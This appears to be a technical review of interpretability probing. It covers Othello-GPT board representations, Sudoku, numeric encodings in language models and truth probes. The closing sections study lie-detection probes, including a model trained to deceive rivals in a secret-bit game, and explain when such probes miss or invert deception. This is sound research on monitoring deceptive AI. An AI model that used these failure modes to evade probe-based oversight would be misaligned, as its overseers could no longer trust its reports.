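The theorem about networks with equal outputs applies only to the final layer, where a linear step turns the state into scores. Some linear relations also hold in earlier layers. Lee and Kondor moved a sentiment probe between the middle layers of Pythia models and lost only about 0.01 in AUC compared with a probe trained on the target model. However, they have no proof that such relations must exist there, and suggest that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries.

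In the board-game example, one network could hold $r$ and $s$ in a middle layer, and another could hold $a$ and $s$. Each pair determines the other, since $a = rs$ and $r = as$, so later layers could produce identical outputs from both. But no affine map turns one pair into the other. If the four positions are equally common, a linear probe for the disc's colour, $a$, would be at chance on the first network and perfect on the second. A linear probe for $r$, whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, would give the opposite result.

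## Board games: probing for the wrong description of the position

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and probed it for the colour of every disc. Linear probes did badly, and the researchers concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. The next year, other researchers read the board from the same network with a linear probe by changing only what the probe was trained to predict.

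### A transformer trained on lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc can flip many times in a game, so working out the board position from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

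Li and colleagues wrote each game as a sequence of squares, such as E3, D3, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that it had not simply memorized games, they trained another copy on games that never opened with C4, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02% on games it had not seen.

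### Why the encoding looked nonlinear

Each probe classified squares as black, white or empty. The best linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, and the best two-layer MLP probes misclassified 1.7%. On a network with random weights, both kinds of probe misclassified at least 25%, so the MLP probes were not simply computing the board from the moves on their own.

The linear probes did worse on colour than their overall accuracy suggests, because that figure combines all three classes. On average over a whole game, about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on about half of the other 53%, an error rate of 26.5%. The linear probes' lowest error on the random network was almost the same, 26.7%. As Li and colleagues point out, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so it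 makes sense that a random network preserves some of this information. Training the network improved the linear probes by only about six percentage points.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the information the MLP probes had found. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They measured error as the number of illegal squares predicted plus the number of legal squares missed. The edit reduced the average error from 2.23 to 0.22 on one set of 1,000 cases, and from 1.76 to 0.18 on another set with boards that no legal game can reach. Edits based on the linear probes produced larger errors than making no edit.

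The failure of the linear edits wasn't independent evidence against a linear encoding, because the edits pushed activations along directions that the linear probes had learned for black and white. If black and white was the wrong target, the probes and the edits would both fail. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

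Nanda and colleagues kept the network and the linear readout but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly, with layers numbered as in their paper.

| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | MLP, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty | Linear, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
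| 0 | 62.2 | – | 90.9 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 34.7 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 34.5 |

The linear probes for black and white stay near 75% accuracy from layer 1 onwards, close to the 73.5% that a probe would get by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colours. A linear probe with the new target beats the MLP, a more powerful probe with a harder target, at every layer where both have scores.

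The random-network column exaggerates the contrast, since always predicting "empty" would be right nearly half the time. Nanda and colleagues also give a stricter baseline, which picks the most common state of each square at each point in the game and scores 61.8%. The linear probes for mine and yours also score well above this baseline.

Editing the network also became simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer. Over 1,000 test cases, the average error was 2.723 with no edit, 0.12 with the earlier gradient method and 0.10 with the added vector. The two methods work about equally well, so these numbers alone don't support either account of the encoding over the other. The argument for the linear account is that adding a fixed vector achieves what previously required repeated optimization against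 an MLP. Some of the network's attention heads also fit the linear account, attending only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's.

### How the target came to light

Nanda reached this result by tracing the network's computation rather than trying one target after another. He took two games that differed only in the last move, which made square C0 legal in one and illegal in the other (he numbers the columns from 0). He then copied the activations of individual neurons from one run into the other to see which ones affected the network's score for C0. Copying a single neuron in layer 5 recovered 75% of the effect.

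Next he looked at the positions in which this neuron was most active. Some had a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and others had the colours reversed. Within a game the neuron tended to fire on every other move, odd in some games and even in others. When he reversed the colours on alternate moves before averaging the boards, he found that the neuron fired when D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, a disc placed there would enclose the one on D1. The neuron was detecting one way that C0 can be a legal move.

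Nanda guessed that linear probes had failed because the encoding changed with every turn, so he trained separate probes on odd and even moves and got the near-perfect results described earlier. In hindsight, the encoding suits the task well. Swapping the colour of every disc would turn black's legal moves into white's, so a network that tracks which discs belong to the player about to move can use a single procedure to predict moves for both players.

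Researchers had disagreed about the outcome beforehand. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the MLP probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear. Nanda leaned towards a linear one but had taken the successful edits as moderate evidence against it. Olah was right, and Wattenberg became a co-author of the paper that established the linear encoding. Olah's prediction deserves more credit than an explanation after the fact, but it is still only one prediction about one small network.

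### What survived from the first paper

Li and colleagues claimed that the network computes the state of the board and uses it to choose moves. Both claims held up, and they mattered more than the claim about nonlinearity. The simpler edits made the evidence that the network uses the board state more convincing. Li and colleagues were also right that linear probes fail when the labels are black, white and empty. Their mistake was to infer from a failure with one set of labels that the representation itself was nonlinear.

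Their MLP probes also kept them from making a worse mistake. Their linear probes had error rates of 20.4% on the trained network and 26.7% on the random one, and from those results alone they could easily have concluded that Othello-GPT barely tracked the board.

Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and the second description may be more natural because Newton's law uses the square. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on which variable the researcher chooses.

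The description in terms of mine and yours may not be final either. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, note that separate linear probes treat the 192 combinations of square and state as unrelated. Their probe instead learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state (mine, yours or empty), and computes a matrix $B(h)$ linearly from the activation. It scores each combination as

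$$r_s^\top B(h)\, f_c.$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size without using the structure of the board reduced their accuracy to 85%. Edits based on the new probe also brought the network's errors close to zero. Edits from three different descriptions of the board have now worked on Othello-GPT, so a successful edit can show that the network uses the information, but not which description matches the network's own format. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the network itself separates squares from states.

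### Does the network really work from a board?

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board. The accuracy of their board probes also fell towards the end of the game. Researchers commonly describe the network as updating a representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does, but this account is incomplete for the second half of a game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network had stopped computing the full board because it was no longer needed, or had learned a shortcut because the full board was too hard to compute. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average error of 0.112 compared with 1.988 for no edit, so the network still used it to some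 extent.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello moves all predicted the next move almost perfectly when they had enough data, and that their board features were very similar after alignment into a common space. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, were more sceptical. They criticized standard probes for being sensitive to how one writes down the state, and gave black and white versus mine and yours as their example. Their own test avoids that choice. They assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a small set of labelled games and looked at its predictions for other games. After repeating this with many random labellings, they asked two things:

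- When two sequences of moves lead to the same position, how often does the network give them the same label?
- When two sequences lead to different positions, how often does it give them different labels?

A network that generalizes by board position should score highly on both. The Othello models instead tended to generalize by the set of legal next moves, treating different boards as similar if they allowed the same moves.

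This does not make the earlier result another false positive, because the methods test different things. Probes test what the activations contain, edits test what the predictions depend on, and fine-tuning tests which features a network picks up most readily when it learns something new. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones, which may explain the difference in results. If the network holds both the board and the legal moves in accessible form, a few labelled examples could easily lead it to generalize according to the legal moves rather than the board. But the probes are not reliable evidence of a "world model" if that term means that a network will apply its knowledge of the board to new tasks.

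The training data matter too. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best MLP probes misread 9.4% of squares. Cao and colleagues describe later work in which such a model predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. The model also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The evidence for an internal board is therefore much stronger for the network trained on random play.

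### One game under two sets of names

In Othello networks, one encoding of the board can also look like two unrelated ones when probe directions are compared directly. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a transformer on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but shuffled names for the squares. For each game, they fitted linear probes to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, then compared the two sets of probe directions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.03, no higher than for random directions, but it rose to 0.98 after they rotated one set to match the other.

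Part of that increase is automatic, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even randomized probe directions to a similarity of 0.68. In a more convincing test, Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to pairs of activations from matching games and then applied it to new games of ordinary Othello. When they rotated the activations at any layer except the last, the network predicted the matching moves in the shuffled game almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions for that game were far worse than random guessing. A researcher who trained a probe on one game and applied it unchanged to the other would probably have got a false negative, even though the two encodings differed only by a rotation.

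Low similarity did not always mean poor transfer, though. In another mixture, the second game had different rules, including one that removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them. The probes for the two games had a similarity of only about 0.67 before rotation, but the directions from ordinary Othello edited the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own directions.

### Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes

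In Sudoku, researchers may be probing the wrong unit altogether, whereas in Othello they had the right unit, the square, but described its contents wrongly. A Sudoku player starts with a 9×9 grid that contains some digits, called clues, and fills in the rest so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each move is a token that names a cell and a digit. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles. They probed its activations at the marker that follows the last clue, before the network had placed any digits.

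They first trained linear probes on the obvious target, the digit in each cell, and accuracy levelled off at 80% from layer 4. With the Othello case in mind, they then probed for each cell's candidates, the digits that do not yet appear in its row, column or box. These probes had an exact-match score of 1.0 in layers 4 to 6, where a cell counts as correct only if all nine yes-or-no answers are right. Probes for whether a given digit appears in a given row, column or box also reached 1.0 in the middle layers.

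The two successes are closely related. For one digit and one empty cell, let $R$, $C$ and $B$ each be 1 if the digit already appears in the cell's row, column or box, and 0 if it does not. The digit is a candidate exactly when

$$R + C + B = 0.$$

A linear probe that can read the three terms only has to check whether their sum is below one half. The directions of the candidate probes suggest that they work this way. Suppose that each direction were minus the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. Two probes for the same digit would then have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if their cells share one of these groups, 2/3 if they share two, such as a row and a box, and 0 if they share none. At layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured similarities of about 0.33, 0.65 and 0, respectively.

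The contents of a filled cell do not follow in the same way. If a cell contains a 5, then $R$, $C$ and $B$ are all 1 for that digit, but they are also all 1 if the row, column and box each have a 5 in some other cell. Even a complete list of the digits in every row, column and box may not determine what a cell contains. For example, if row 1 has a 5 in column 1 and a 7 in column 4, and row 2 has a 7 in column 1 and a 5 in column 4, swapping the 5s and 7s in these four cells leaves every row, column and box with the same digits. The remaining cells also have the same candidates and the same solution in both grids, so a network that only has to fill in those cells does not need to distinguish the two grids.

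Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network uses the directions for rows, columns and boxes by editing the activations for 300 grids to indicate that the next digit was already in its row, column and box. The edit changed the top prediction in 99% of cases. At layer 4, it lowered the score for the original placement by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The 99% is less decisive than it sounds, because the edit changed the top prediction almost as often (98.7%) at the earliest layer tested, well before layer 4, where they say this representation first appears.

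Kniazev and Fijalkow got more specific evidence by disabling single attention heads. They tested three heads, each of which attends mainly to one region of the grid, such as the bottom three rows. Disabling a head raised the scores of illegal placements in its region by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered the scores of those in a comparable region.

The probes for rows, columns and boxes also nearly gave a false negative. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied them to later steps of the solution, the exact-match score fell steadily towards zero, as if the network were representing the grid less and less accurately. But for probes from layers 4 to 7, the AUC stayed at about 1.0, so the directions still separated present digits from absent ones. As the grid fills up, almost every digit is present in almost every row, so the cutoff the probes had learned on sparse grids no longer fits.

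### Is the 80% a false negative?

A linear probe could score close to 80% using only which digits appear in each row, column and box. It could give each digit the score $R + C + B$, where each term is 1 if the digit appears in the cell's row, column or box respectively and 0 otherwise, and choose the highest. The digit in the cell always scores 3, so the probe can go wrong only when another digit also scores 3. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't establish that the network has substantial knowledge of the cells, even if chance is one in nine.

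One can estimate how often that happens. Suppose that a puzzle has 24 clues scattered at random, so that each other cell is a clue with probability $q = 23/80$. In the finished grid, a given other digit appears once in the cell's box. Half the time it is also in the cell's row or column, and two clues are then enough to give it a score of 3. Otherwise it takes three clues. The probability is therefore

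$$p = \tfrac12 q^2 + \tfrac12 q^3 \approx 0.053.$$

With eight other digits and a random choice between ties, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^9}{9p} \approx 0.81.$$

It would be 84% with 22 clues and 78% with 26. Clues in real puzzles are not scattered randomly, so the close match with 80% may be partly luck. Still, the probes could reach their score even if the network did not store the contents of any cell at this position.

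The comparison with Othello supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. In Othello, an MLP probe recovered the colours with up to 98.7% accuracy, so the information was present and the linear probe failed because of its form. Kniazev and Fijalkow used only linear probes on the cells. They conclude that the contents are not "cleanly linearly encoded", which is probably correct and is the most the evidence supports. Concluding from the 80% that the network does not represent the state of the puzzle would be a false negative, because the other probes show that it does.

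The network also uses information about individual cells. The final layer has 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has a single candidate left, and every cell has at least one such neuron. In grids where two cells had a single candidate left, disabling the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct digit there by 0.59. Each clue's token specifies both the cell and the digit, so the contents of the clue cells also remain available at earlier positions in the sequence, and later layers can retrieve them through attention.

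The natural next test is an MLP probe for cell contents at the same position. A score near 100% would mean that the network stores the full grid there in a form that linear probes miss, as with the colours in Othello. A score still near 80% would make it more likely that the network stores only the information needed to fill the remaining cells.

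## Numbers and truth values in language models

With Othello-GPT, the success of the MLP probes indicated that the linear probes had missed something. Researchers who probed larger language models for the values of numbers had no such indication, because their linear and MLP probes did about equally well. The problem became clear only after other researchers probed for a different target. Truth probes have the further problem that they can learn some other property that happens to agree with truth on every training example.

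### A close correlation and imprecise values

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave three open language models 9,000 addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict $\log_2 x$ for a number $x$ in the problem. They used the logarithm because the numbers themselves varied too widely for a stable fit. The predictions correlated closely with the true logarithms at every layer. But when they converted the predictions back to ordinary numbers, fewer than half were within 1% of the true value, whichever layer they used.

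Both results can hold because a number's logarithm depends mostly on how many digits it has. Each extra digit adds about 3.32 to $\log_2 x$. The nine lengths were equally common, so differences in length contribute a variance of $3.32^2 \times (9^2-1)/12 \approx 73.6$. If numbers of the same length are uniformly distributed, the variance within a length is only about 0.7. A probe that picked up nothing but the length would therefore reach

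$$R^2 = \frac{73.6}{73.6+0.7} \approx 0.99.$$

A 1% error in $x$ is an error of 0.014 in $\log_2 x$. Even with an R² of 0.9999 and normally distributed errors, only about 13% of predictions would be within 1% of $x$. In the first layer, the predictions barely varied among numbers of the same length.

Zhu and colleagues considered two explanations for the imprecision: the models might use a nonlinear encoding that the probe could not read, or the encoding itself might be imprecise. To test the first explanation, they trained MLP probes with 256 hidden units, which did no better. They concluded that models encode values linearly or nearly so, and that information lost in the encoding would inevitably cause errors in arithmetic. But the MLP probes had the same logarithmic target and only about 7,200 training examples, too few to be sure of learning a more complicated encoding, so their failure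 to do better is weak evidence that there was none.

One of their own experiments suggested a different encoding. They ran Mistral-7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, on 5678 + 1234 and replaced activations with those from a run where the first number was 9999. At the third digit, a probe can read the value of the digits so far, which is 567 in the first run and 999 in the other. Replacing the activation at that digit changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had become 5698. The model had used the single digit rather than the longer value that the probe could read.

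They also added the probe's direction to the activations in six consecutive layers, and the model then gave a larger answer 73% of the time. This is evidence that the direction affects the size of the answer, but little evidence of how precisely it does so, because any larger number counted as a success.

### One circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B adds several numbers and the right answer is 833, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. About 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. A model that added imprecise values would mostly give wrong answers close to the right one. The pattern is surprising in Llama 3, which has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999 and so does not receive the digits separately.

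They trained one probe for each digit, using the clock-hand encoding with ten positions as the target. Each probe was still linear, and they converted its two outputs into an angle and then a digit. On numbers left out of training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

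The comparison with a single circle exaggerates the difference. Levy and Geva used numbers up to 2,000, so neighbouring values on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, while neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. A little noise would therefore ruin a reading of the whole number without affecting a reading of its digits. Their tests of other bases are more informative, because digits in base 9 or 11 are spaced about as widely on their circles as decimal digits. Accuracy in bases other than 10 was typically no more than 20%.

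To check whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles, the researchers gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle. For the tens digit, this should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar edit along a linear direction for the value worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact answers means the model may also encode the same number in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge.

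These results may seem to conflict with the helix described in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, but a probe for the tens digit would work on the helix too. On its circle of period 100, a number with tens digit $t$ and units digit $u$ lies at an angle of

$$36t + 3.6u \text{ degrees}.$$

The second term ranges from 0 to 32.4 degrees. A linear probe can rotate everything back by 16.2 degrees, leaving an error of at most 16.2 degrees. Rounding to the nearest digit tolerates errors of up to 18 degrees, so without noise the probe would always be right. Moving to the opposite side of this circle also changes the tens digit by five. The same argument works for the hundreds digit if there is a circle of period 1,000. The digit probes are therefore good evidence for circles with periods tied to powers of ten, but they do not show that the model stores each digit separately.

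### Four probes on the same embeddings

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues directly compared several assumptions about how language models encode numbers (*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, 2025). They studied embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, in three families of open models: Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2. The models had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and each represented every integer from 0 to 999 as a single token. The table lists the four probes, where $x$ is a token's embedding.

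| Probe | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $a^\top x + b$ | The value increases along one direction |
| Log-linear | $\exp(a^\top x + b) - 1$ | The logarithm increases along one direction |
| Binary | $(W_{\text{out}}B)^\top(W_{\text{in}}x)$ | The embedding reflects the number's binary digits |
| Sinusoidal | $(W_{\text{out}}S)^\top(W_{\text{in}}x)$ | The embedding reflects waves of several frequencies |

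The first two probes output a number, which the researchers rounded. The other two give each of the 1,000 numbers a score and choose the highest. In these, $W_{\text{in}}$ reduces the embedding to 100 coordinates. The fixed matrix $B$ has a column of binary digits for each number, while $S$ has a column $s_v$ of sines and cosines for each number $v$. Training sets $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, so the sinusoidal probe's score for $v$ is

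$$(W_{\text{out}}s_v)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

An ordinary label probe could not be tested on unseen numbers, because each model has only one embedding for 42 and the probe would have to train on it. The sinusoidal probe instead calculates the weights for 42 from its sines and cosines, using a $W_{\text{out}}$ learned from other numbers.

Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probes on each group after training them on the others. At test time, the probes that score every number had to choose among all 1,000. The researchers also tested random vectors and the real embeddings shuffled among the numbers as controls. Accuracy was zero in both controls, so the waves built into the probe could not produce the right answers on their own. On the real embeddings, the sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect for almost every model and consistently beat the other three.

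They say this contradicts the finding that models encode numbers linearly, but that depends on what "linearly" means. A linear readout with the right target can recover the value, as in the circle calculation earlier, because each score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. No single direction encodes the value precisely enough to recover it. The two studies also differ in that Zhu and colleagues probed later layers and much longer numbers.

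### Repairing four numbers

If the sinusoidal encoding matters to the model, numbers whose embeddings depart from it should cause errors. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only the tokens 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the embeddings of these four tokens until it read them correctly. The model's error rate then fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions that involved one of the four numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications.

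This suggests that the model reads numbers in roughly the form the probe assumes. But it is a small experiment on one small model, and most of the errors remained. Llama 3 1B made errors in only 2.58% of additions in the main test, so even after the repair these numbers gave it unusual trouble. (The two sets of problems also differed in other ways, such as how many had large answers.)

Across the models tested, between zero and 41% of arithmetic errors involved a misread number. The share tended to be higher where the probe misread more numbers, which would happen even if the misreadings were unrelated to the errors. Imprecise embeddings therefore seem to explain some arithmetic errors, but far from all.

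### A model that fails the better probe

The sinusoidal probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern found in the other models. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, compared with 22% and 28% for OLMo 2 1B. A researcher who relied on the sinusoidal probe would have badly underestimated how well the 32-billion-parameter model represents numbers.

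There are at least two possible explanations. The embeddings could hold the values in a form that none of the four probes fits, or they could serve mainly as labels that later layers use to look up the values, since any 1,000 distinct vectors are enough to tell the numbers apart. Kadlčík and colleagues do not determine which is correct, but they say that their method requires knowing the encoding in advance and does not apply to this model. Assuming a sinusoidal encoding corrected one false negative, but it would have produced another for this model.

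### Numbers in running text

In a follow-up from October 2025, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, probed later layers while models read ordinary text, such as recipes and medical notes. Their new probe learns the frequency $f_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and size $a_j$ of each wave. Its score for a number $v$ is

$$\sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j v)\,(W_{\text{in}}x)_j.$$

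Across six models, this probe and the earlier sinusoidal one were in most cases more than 90% accurate on numbers absent from the training data. Accuracy was lowest in the first and last layers. For Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. A researcher who trained a probe on artificial examples and tested it on real ones could therefore get a false negative even with the right kind of probe.

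TunedLens, a general-purpose tool, uses a learned linear map to turn a layer's activation into a prediction of the model's output. Long numbers take up several tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues tested how much information about the earlier tokens remained in the activation at the last one. TunedLens was about 50% accurate for the token two positions back and could not recover anything earlier. The sinusoidal probe recovered the preceding token with 99% accuracy and had some success farther back, but its accuracy was close to zero five positions back.

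The new probe also mishandles the first item in a list. When the researchers used it for days of the week and months, every error was on Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, so the errors came from the probe and not from how the models encode Monday and January.

The title calls these representations universal, but the study did not retest OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception, because hardware limits ruled out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

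### When a plain linear probe works

For small counts, an ordinary linear probe may be enough. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times a word appeared in a list. Given "apple" ten times, Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, but a linear probe for the number of words had an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings. The counts ran from 3 to 15 with a variance of 14, so an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of only 0.37.

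Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the correct count and that a late MLP layer overwrites it. However, the probe may have succeeded by detecting the prompt's length. Its 13 prompts differed only in the number of repetitions, so a longer prompt always meant a higher count, and Venkatesh reports no test that separates length from count. Removing the suspected MLP layer from Llama-3.2-1B changed some of its wrong answers but did not restore the correct answer for ten words. The probe's success is good evidence that something closely tied to the count is linearly readable, but much weaker evidence that the model has counted the words.

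### Truth and the word "not"

A truth probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small neural network, and trained it on LLaMA 30B's activations for simple affirmative sentences. They tested it on scientific facts that were not in the training set, such as "The earth orbits the sun", and on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy at three layers. For the last column, the training data also included the affirmative facts and 550 negated sentences about companies.

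| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with added training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences, rather than truth itself. They also tested a method that trains a probe without labels, using pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. The method requires only that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and that each be close to 0 or 1. A probe can meet both conditions by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. At two of the three layers, the trained probes did almost exactly that, and accuracy was close to chance.

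Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a structure that could explain the failure of the first probe. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. They approximated the activation for a sentence about topic $i$ as

$$h = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic. Along $t_G$, true sentences lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along $t_P$, they switch sides. When the researchers used $t_P$ alone to classify new topics in LLaMA3-8B, it was highly accurate on affirmative sentences and almost always wrong on negated ones.

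Suppose a linear probe learns the direction that separates true affirmative sentences from false ones, which is $t_G + t_P$. For a negated sentence, its score relative to the topic's average is

$$\tau\,(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P) = \tau\,\big(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\big).$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the score is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels negated sentences the wrong way round, which would fit accuracies of 37% to 41%. The match is only qualitative, because Levinstein and Herrmann used a different model and a nonlinear probe. The negated sentences they added may have helped so little because there were only 550 of them, compared with about 16,000 affirmative ones.

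An ordinary linear probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences was 94.5% accurate on new topics. A new method based on $t_G$ did about as well on new topics and better on lies told in role-play, where it classified 95% of 104 clear-cut replies correctly, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe. However, the new method was only 75% accurate on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues also found that true and false sentences about cities remained linearly separable after they removed both directions, so some of what a truth probe learns can be specific to a topic.

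### Two labels that always agree

On affirmative sentences, $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are the same label, so affirmative data alone cannot show which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

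With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same. Training a probe for one on ally trials is therefore the same procedure as training a probe for the other. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's scores satisfy

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

If the probe follows the required answer, it will score below 0.5 as a truth probe, even if the true bit can be read perfectly from the activations.

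Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model, with rewards for playing the game well, until it gave rivals the wrong bit every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, which means their predictions were almost completely reversed. Probes trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the bit was still there. These probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not measure how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The reversal did not occur in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In those models, probes trained on ally trials had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

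### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Next, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions for dealing with rivals, without changing the model's weights. A single probe, trained on one instruction and then frozen, had an AUC for truth between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on the ally trials for each instruction, the AUC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, this wider range would suggest that some instructions reversed the model's representation of truth.

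Bürger's formula suggests how the refitted probes could vary so much. Let $p$ now be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, so that $\tau p$ is the required answer. If the activations contain both labels along different directions, a probe that gives them weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ outputs

$$\tau(\alpha+\beta) \text{ for an ally}, \qquad \tau(\alpha-\beta) \text{ for a rival}.$$

Fitting a probe on ally trials favours a large sum of the weights but does not determine which weight is larger. A small change in the activations could therefore change which one is larger and move the AUC on rival trials from near 1 to near 0. In the most extreme case, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials for the same instruction, but their AUCs on its rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. The model's behaviour did not explain the spread, because the model deceived rivals 80.3% of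 the time under one instruction and 80.5% under another, while the refitted probes' AUCs were 0.998 and 0.080, respectively.

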